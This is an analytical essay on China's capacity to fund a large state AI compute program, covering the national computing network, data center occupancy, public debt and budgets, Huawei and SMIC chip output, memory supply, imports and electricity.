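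Liu Yunjie, a network engineer, makes the fullest case for pooling the country's computing power in an article published in the party journal *Qiushi* in October 2026. In the article, which Ginger River Review translated as *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, he calls computing power a matter of national security and warns that a shortage would hold back industry and even defense. He argues that China can't copy the Western approach of relying on the best chips, so it should link many weaker data centers with fast networks and run them as a single computer. He cites tests in which training a large model at sites 2,000 kilometers apart was 98% as efficient as training it at one site. If that holds for the largest models, China could do a very large training run across data centers it built for other purposes.

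Liu compares the computing network to the railway rather than the bomb, and other descriptions of it are equally peaceful. Wang Jinping, the head of a Chinese information industry association, presented it as part of the country's basic infrastructure (Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026)), and experts quoted by Global Times likened the related communications plan to the American "information superhighway" of the 1990s. Xi has often praised the spirit of Two Bombs, One Satellite when speaking to scientists in general, but the direct comparison with AI seems to come more from writers such as Jiao and Sun than from the documents about the computing network.

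These comparisons are weak evidence about intentions, but they fit how officials justify the spending. The government is planning the six networks partly to raise domestic demand and steady economic growth, as it did with railways in 2008. Planners can therefore consider the program a success if people use what it builds, whether or not a Chinese company trains the world's best model.

### Wide use or a race to the frontier?

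Some evidence suggests that Beijing mostly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices. The advisory firm Trivium China found in *Xi's Big Bet* that the party's Central Committee ranked a stronger manufacturing base above technological self-reliance at its October 2025 meeting. Bloomberg describes the national network as a way to spread AI through health care, transport and city management.

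Official forecasts also imply little growth in spending. China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), up 146% in a year. Liu Wenqiang, of a government-affiliated industry research center, expects nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030, with 85% of it running finished models rather than training new ones, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). China added about 1,540 exaflops in the latest year, and reaching 10,000 by the end of 2030 would take about 1,740 a year. Since the same money should buy more computation each year, spending would hardly need to grow. A government planning an all-out race would presumably expect capacity to grow faster.

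The 85% share for running models is compatible with either aim, because a company with the world's best model would also need most of its chips to serve customers. In July, the planning commission's list of AI priorities put innovation, including the training of large models, first and applications second (证券时报's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026)).

The finances of the leading developers are better evidence. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese AI developer, so it probably wouldn't be short of money if Beijing were running anything like a Manhattan Project. Rhodium estimates that all Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, and that the AI labs' revenue covers less than 8% of what the 13 companies are investing. So far the state has mostly left companies to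 cover the difference from their other businesses.

Evidence up to November 2026 suggests that the government is paying mainly for wide use of AI. That could change quickly, because data centers built for general use can also train models if they have suitable chips and good enough connections.

### Empty racks

China's central government openly worries that local governments are building too much computing capacity. In August 2025 a vice-minister was already calling for orderly development, and a national platform was offering idle computing power in the west to customers in the east. People's Daily Online's *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (2025) gives the example of a Beijing health care company that paid 10,000 yuan to run an AI job in Ningxia, when buying and maintaining its own servers would typically have cost more than 2 million. Such a low price may mean that the owner of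 the computing power had few other customers.

The planning commission warned in July 2026 that regions should not all rush into computing projects at once. In October, Xi visited Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, and cautioned against blind competition, but he also wanted the follow-up projects finished on schedule, according to CGTN's *From 'potato capital' to 'token city'* (2026). Ulanqab had signed 109 computing center projects by August, though signed projects are a poor guide to spending. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* reports that 22 projects were under construction in the city's high-tech zone, the center of the boom.

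The most recent national figure comes from *Study Times*, a newspaper of the party's main training school. It put the occupancy of data center racks at 71.4% at the end of June 2026, as The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reports. Occupancy measures the share of racks in use, not how hard their chips are working, so reports of very low chip use and 71% occupancy can both be accurate. If the chips in the occupied racks hypothetically ran 40% of the time, China would be using less than 29% of the computing capacity it would have with every rack in use and every chip running constantly.

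Racks are empty for several reasons. SemiAnalysis, which calls the idea that China's data centers are empty a "lazy" assumption, says many older buildings can't handle AI servers and would be expensive to convert. Vacancies can therefore exist alongside a shortage of usable space. Goldman Sachs found that customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because they couldn't get enough chips. Those racks should fill once chips arrive, but a badly located old building may never find a tenant.

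*Study Times* was more concerned about centers that local state-backed companies had filled with cheap or mid-range chips, which can't keep up with newer models. Filling a rack with chips that nobody wants wastes more money than leaving it empty, because the hardware costs much more than the space it occupies. If the servers are still installed, the rack probably also counts as occupied.

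## What would limit a larger Chinese effort?

For the next few years, China would probably run short of chips before it ran short of money. It already spends about 0.8% of GDP on AI compute, most of it company money. At 2025 GDP, raising that share to 1% would take 0.28 trillion yuan a year more than now, for a total of 1.4 trillion. Reaching 2% would take 1.7 trillion more than now (2.8 trillion in total), and reaching 5% would take 5.9 trillion more than now (7.0 trillion in total). The 5.9 trillion increase equals the entire government deficit planned for 2026.

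### What the budget can bear

The table compares each sum with the main pools of public money and with total investment in China. The budget figures come from the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). The figure for total investment, 38.8% of GDP, comes from the IMF's yearly review of the economy, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026).

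| Compared with | Trillion yuan | 1% of GDP | 2% of GDP | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National general budget, 2026 | 30.0 | 5% | 9% | 23% |
| Central general budget, 2026 | 15.0 | 9% | 19% | 47% |
| Central government's own spending, 2026 | 4.5 | 31% | 62% | 154% |
| Defense budget, 2026 | 1.9 | 73% | 147% | 367% |
| Ultra-long special treasury bonds, 2026 | 1.3 | 108% | 216% | 539% |
| All investment, 2025 | 54.4 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.9% |

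China's central government has less room for new spending than one might expect from the size of its budget. About 10.4 trillion of the 15 trillion yuan goes to local governments, which run schools and hospitals. Of the 4.5 trillion it spends directly, 3.2 trillion goes to defense, interest and science. The remaining 1.3 trillion, which covers everything else, is slightly less than 1% of GDP.

The same sums look manageable next to total investment. Even 5% of GDP is about an eighth of what Chinese companies, households and governments invest each year. Whether the budget or total investment is the better comparison depends on how much of that investment the state can steer.

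Mao's planners could steer nearly all investment. Once they approved a steelworks, the state budget paid for it with a grant, supply bureaus sent the steel and cement, and ministries assigned the engineers. State enterprises handed most of their profits to the budget, so they had little money to invest in anything else. To raise the share of GDP going to one program, planners mainly had to decide what to stop building and how far they could hold down consumption.

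Today's government has to work through banks, bonds, funds and companies. For example, to fund 100 billion yuan of new data centers, it could put in 20 billion from special treasury bonds, local governments could add 20 billion from their own bonds, and state banks could lend the other 60 billion to the telecom companies that build the data centers. Only 20 billion would count as central government money, but public bodies and state firms would owe the full 100 billion.

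Bank lending makes a large program easier to start than the budget comparison suggests. The IMF's figures for total social financing, the official measure of credit in the economy, imply about 34 trillion yuan of new credit in 2025. A program costing 1% of GDP would equal 4% of that credit, and one costing 5% of GDP would equal 21%. But unlike Mao's grants, loans have to be repaid. If a bank lends to a data center that has no customers, the loan goes bad and the state has to rescue the bank, the borrower or both.

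### Debt, savings and idle builders

The government has already borrowed heavily in this way. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, puts official public debt at 69% of GDP at the end of 2025. Companies that local governments set up to borrow for them owed another 51%. Counting these companies and state investment funds, the IMF estimates total public debt at 126.6% of GDP and the 2025 deficit at 14.3%. The IMF thinks China will eventually have to improve its budget balance by about 7% of GDP to stop the debt from growing faster than the economy. If the state borrowed to fund a permanent AI program of 5% of GDP, the improvement needed would rise to about 12% of GDP.

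Local governments are in the worst position because they relied on selling land. The IMF's measure of what land sales add to public finances fell from 2.4% of GDP in 2020 to 0.7% in 2025. The central government is borrowing more to make up for this. According to Caixin Global's *China's 2026 Budget Signals a Historic Shift in Offloading Local Debt* (2026), new government debt will reach 11.89 trillion yuan in 2026. Some of that only replaces hidden local debt or pays overdue bills. Interest already takes almost a fifth of the central government's own spending. MERICS, a German research institute on China, doubts in *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) that large spending increases can continue.

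On the other hand, China saved 42.1% of its GDP in 2025 and invested 38.8% at home, so 3.3% went abroad. In principle, the savings that go abroad could instead pay for an AI program of 1 or 2% of GDP without any cut in other domestic investment, but they couldn't cover a program of 5%.

Borrowing is also cheap, because Chinese savers have few alternatives to state banks, and the banks buy government bonds. The ten-year government bond paid 1.8% in 2025. If the state borrowed 2% of GDP every year for five years at that rate, it would add 14 trillion yuan of debt and about 250 billion yuan of yearly interest. The central government expects to pay 874 billion yuan in interest in 2026, so its interest bill would rise by nearly 30%. That would strain the budget but not cause a crisis, and the IMF rates the overall risk to China's public debt as moderate.

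China also has spare construction capacity. Investment has fallen from 42.7% of GDP in 2021 to 38.8%, largely because of the property slump, so a program costing 2% of GDP would restore only about half of the decline. The IMF estimates that the economy produced about 1% less than it could have in 2025. Construction firms could build more data centers, but buildings and power are only about a fifth of the cost of AI compute, and spare capacity in industries like cement can't be used to make memory chips.

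Weak consumption leaves China with a lot of saving to lend, but it is also why many economists want the government to spend on households instead. The IMF calculates that doubling social spending in the more rural regions would cost 1.0% of GDP a year and raise private consumption by 1.8% of GDP. An AI program of the same size would probably raise demand by less, especially if it bought imported chips.

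China could finance a program costing 1% of GDP without much difficulty, and one costing 2% for several years if its leaders accepted more debt. A 5% program would exceed both the savings now going abroad and the economy's idle capacity, so people would have to consume less or the state would have to cancel a very large amount of other investment.

### How many chips China can get

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI made this estimate by adding up the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei can obtain, because HBM is scarcer than processors.

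| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six depends on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year, so Huawei will need a new source of memory in 2027 just to keep output steady. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT has reportedly begun early production runs of HBM3E, a more advanced type. Huawei sells chips with HBM it designed itself but doesn't say who manufactures it.

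The 1.5 million figure is uncertain. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Huawei was planning for up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each use two dies, so that would have been enough for only 800,000 chips. But a later *Wall Street Journal* report also gave 1.5 million, and IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of 2026 is compatible with that figure if production sped up in the second half.

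SMIC, which makes the processor dies, seems to have capacity to spare. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 143 dies the size of the Ascend 950's, roughly 400 square millimeters each. SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of dies that work. If the yield is 40%, which is only an assumption, a wafer gives 57 working dies, enough for 28 chips. A third of SMIC's 2026 capacity would then be enough for nearly 7 million chips a year, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei.

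Yield still affects what Huawei can design. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 40% of the 400-square-millimeter dies work, only about 22% of dies as large as the 910C's would. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the 950's dies so much smaller. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC does with similar technology.

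Other Chinese designers need the same factories and memory. Cambricon, one of the largest, wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warns that foundry capacity, yields and HBM could all limit its output. Adding up the companies' targets therefore gives too high a total, because several may be counting on the same wafers.

Imports are even harder to count. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of the year. IDC may have included weaker cards or sales through resellers, while Huang may have meant only Nvidia's main data center chips.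 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are not directly available in China, although smugglers bring in modest quantities of its best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

### The most China could spend in a year

These counts allow a rough ceiling on what China could spend on AI compute in 2026 at current prices. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market in the first half, so the whole market was about 2 million chips. Without Nvidia's and Huawei's, that leaves 744,000 from other suppliers, most of them presumably Chinese. Doubling the first-half figures for Nvidia and the other suppliers, and using Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, gives the year's supply:

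| Supplier | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million |
| Other suppliers, apart from Nvidia | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia | 1.4 million |
| Total | 4.4 million |

The cost then takes three steps.

1. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, Huawei's best current chip. At that price, 4.4 million chips cost $88 billion.
2. If servers, cables and other equipment add half as much again, all the hardware costs $132 billion.
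3. Hardware is about 80% of the total cost, so buildings and power bring it to 132 ÷ 0.8 = $165 billion.

That is 0.8% of China's GDP, the same as the central estimate of what China already spends. The exact match is a coincidence, since the calculation uses an assumed price and server cost. Still, the similarity suggests that Chinese companies are already buying most of the AI chips they can get.

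The true ceiling may be lower. In May, Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, or only $8,000 per chip. If every chip cost that little, the same calculation would give $66 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. But Huawei has since raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, and the calculation leaves out company spending on ordinary servers and foreign data centers.

At $20,000 a chip, each chip brings total spending of $37,500 once servers, buildings and power are included. The three shares of GDP would then require these numbers of chips:

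| Share of GDP | Cost a year | Chips needed | Compared with 2026 supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $207 billion | 5.5 million | 1.3 times |
| 2% | $414 billion | 11.0 million | 2.5 times |
| 5% | $1,035 billion | 27.6 million | 6.3 times |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips for the whole world in 2026. A Chinese program of 5% of GDP would need almost five times that many. Even if China bought more expensive chips at $40,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, it would need 13.8 million a year.

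Permission to import the H200 would help China reach the smaller spending targets. At an assumed $30,000 each, a million H200s and their supporting infrastructure would cost about $56 billion, or 0.27% of GDP, enough to raise China's spending past 1% of GDP. Reaching 2% would take about 4.4 million H200s, or three-quarters of Nvidia's output.

Spending can also rise without any more chips, because buyers bid up the price, so share of GDP is a poor measure of progress while supply is this tight. If all 4.4 million chips cost 60% more and nothing else changed, the total would rise from $165 billion to $218 billion. That would put China just over the target of 1% of GDP with no added computing power. Something like this is already happening in memory, where CXMT's gross margin on its main business reached 85% in the first half of 2026.

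### What more money would buy, and when

Extra money would buy few additional chips in the first year. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. An order placed in January would arrive in September, even if SMIC had idle machines.

China could probably get more chips fastest by making more 950PRs, which don't need HBM. CXMT already makes ordinary memory in large quantities, and the government could press it to supply Huawei ahead of phone makers. But the 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing prompts, which takes a lot of calculation. It is much less suited to generating answers, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's data from memory.

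Huawei's better chip, the 950DT, is already scarce. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them at one data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the number Epoch AI estimates Huawei can make in 2026.

From 2027, money already spent on factories should begin to help. CXMT's three plants can process about 300,000 wafers a month, and the ones it has under construction or discussion could take it past 600,000. It expects volume production at the new Shanghai plant in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The state could speed this up by paying for more factories. (Factories don't count as AI compute, so a government that reacted sensibly to the shortage might spend a great deal without raising the share much.)

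If Chinese companies supply 3 million AI chips in 2026 and increase that by 50% a year, the chips and everything around them would cost 1.1% of GDP in 2028 and 2.1% in 2030. This assumes constant prices, no Nvidia chips, and the IMF's GDP projections. Growth of 50% a year is faster than SMIC's forecast expansion but slower than Huawei's growth this year, which depended partly on the stockpile. Even at that rate, a program costing 2% of GDP would have to wait until about the end of the decade or rely on imports.

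Morgan Stanley is less optimistic, estimating that the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030. If that figure covers only chips, the full cost including servers, buildings and power would be about 1.2 trillion yuan, or 0.7% of that year's GDP.

Some limits would remain however much China spent. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own replacements for the restricted lithography machines until after 2030. It also finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced in 2028, it would still make only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

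China also gets less computing power for its money. Based on their specifications, the 950DT performs about 0.10 trillion operations per second for each dollar, compared with 0.34 trillion for the B300. A 2% program would spend about $221 billion on chips, which would provide only as much computing power as $65 billion of Nvidia's. The disadvantage is smaller for tasks that depend on memory speed, where Epoch AI finds that the two chips may offer the same value. But Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier, so the gap is probably wider in practice.

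### Electricity

Electricity is much less of a problem. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 5.5 million chips in a 1% program would need 11 gigawatts, about the average output of the Three Gorges Dam. A 2% program would need 22 gigawatts, and a 5% program 55.

China generated about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, or an average of roughly 1,150 gigawatts. Growth of 5% a year, close to the recent rate, adds about 57 gigawatts. One year of a program at 1% of GDP would use about a fifth of that growth, and one year at 5% would use nearly all of it. After five years at 5% of GDP, the chips would draw 276 gigawatts, almost a quarter of China's 2024 generation, which even China would have trouble supplying.

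Power plants cost little compared with chips. At the American cost that Berg and Ho used, 11 gigawatts of capacity would cost $12 billion, or 6% of a 1% program. Much of the new wind and solar power is far from the big cities, so using it for AI will require long transmission lines or distant data centers.

Plentiful power partly makes up for weak chips, because Huawei can connect more chips to do the same job. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, whereas Nvidia's comparable system links 72. This works only if there are enough chips to connect.

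### What leaders would have to put aside

If returns on AI disappointed and companies cut back, the state would have to decide whether to pay much more itself. It might also spend more if growth slowed and officials wanted something to build, as they did with railways in 2008, or if leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI endangered the country.

The 2026 budget gives technology a higher priority, but it does not reflect a decision to outspend everyone on AI. Central spending on science and technology will rise by 10%, to 426 billion yuan. The increase of 39 billion yuan is about 0.03% of GDP, and it has to cover everything from basic physics to biomedicine.

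The finance ministry lists other claims on its money, including rural development, elderly care, education, health care, interest payments and support for struggling local governments. Transfers for basic pensions alone will take 1.25 trillion yuan in 2026, nearly as much as a 1% AI program, and that amount will keep rising as the population ages. Government spending on education must stay above 4% of GDP. County governments must fund basic welfare, public salaries and their own running costs before everything else, and provinces must help counties that can't afford them.

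Leaders could break some of these promises, but unpaid teachers and pensioners protest, and the party cares a great deal about stability. The money from ultra-long special treasury bonds is easier to redirect. In 2026 the government will use 800 billion yuan of it for major national strategies and security, 250 billion to subsidize consumers who replace old cars and appliances, and 200 billion for new industrial equipment. Moving the 800 billion to data centers would raise AI spending by 0.57% of GDP without new borrowing. But the same amount supported more than 1,400 large projects in 2025, and the backers of such projects would object to losing the money.

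### Provinces building the same thing

Competition among provinces reduces what extra money would achieve. A province gets jobs, tax revenue and growth from a data center within its borders, but almost nothing from one in a neighboring province, even if that one could serve both. Suppose five cities together have enough customers to fill 100,000 servers. If each expects to win half the market and installs 50,000, the region ends up with 250,000 servers, and 60% of them sit idle.

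Beijing has tried for years to stop local governments from attracting investment with unauthorized tax breaks and subsidies. The finance ministry complains that some still do so "despite repeated prohibitions". It plans to draw up a list of banned subsidies and has forbidden local governments to set up new borrowing companies. The IMF credits competition between local governments with much of China's innovation and growth, but also blames it for overinvestment and duplicated industrial policies.

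A national push on AI could make duplication worse. Chinese officials told the IMF that they would restrict local industrial policies that don't fit national priorities, but would continue to support new priority industries. A mayor who wants a data center can therefore claim to be carrying out national policy. Duplication also does more harm in AI than it did in railways. Two cities that build rival stations waste concrete, which China has in abundance, but two that build rival data centers split a scarce supply of chips, and neither may have enough to train a large model.

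### Would an emergency change this?

A security emergency might raise spending quickly. In 1964, the fighting in Vietnam persuaded Mao's colleagues to support the Third Front within weeks. Today's leaders can tell state banks to lend, and they can borrow more without waiting for the next annual budget, as they did when the government issued additional treasury bonds in late 2023. Part of the special bond money is already set aside for national security, so they wouldn't need to create a new program to pay for data centers. Objections from pensioners or provinces would also count for less if leaders believed the country's survival was at stake.

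China's response to US chip controls so far suggests that foreign pressure may not lead to a much larger effort. The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and Chinese leaders have treated them as a security threat ever since. Yet the 2026 defense budget will rise by 7%, in an 11th straight year of single-digit growth, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026), and the government has mostly left AI spending to companies. A foreign lead in AI is also harder to recognize as an emergency than bombers over a neighboring country, so leaders might argue for years about whether a rival had gained one.

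AI would not necessarily be the top priority in a crisis. If China expected a war over Taiwan, the armed forces would want missiles, ships and ammunition, and planners would want to store more grain and fuel. All of these would have an obvious use in the first month of fighting, unlike a data center that opens two years later.

The strongest objection is that a serious crisis would probably also cut off imports. Without Nvidia's 1.4 million chips, the 2026 ceiling falls from $165 billion to about $113 billion, or 0.54% of GDP. Smuggled memory and foreign parts for chip factories would also become harder to get. Leaders could agree within weeks to spend 2% of GDP and still find very little to buy. In the first year they would probably gain more computing power by taking control of chips that Chinese companies already own, which would cost the budget almost nothing.
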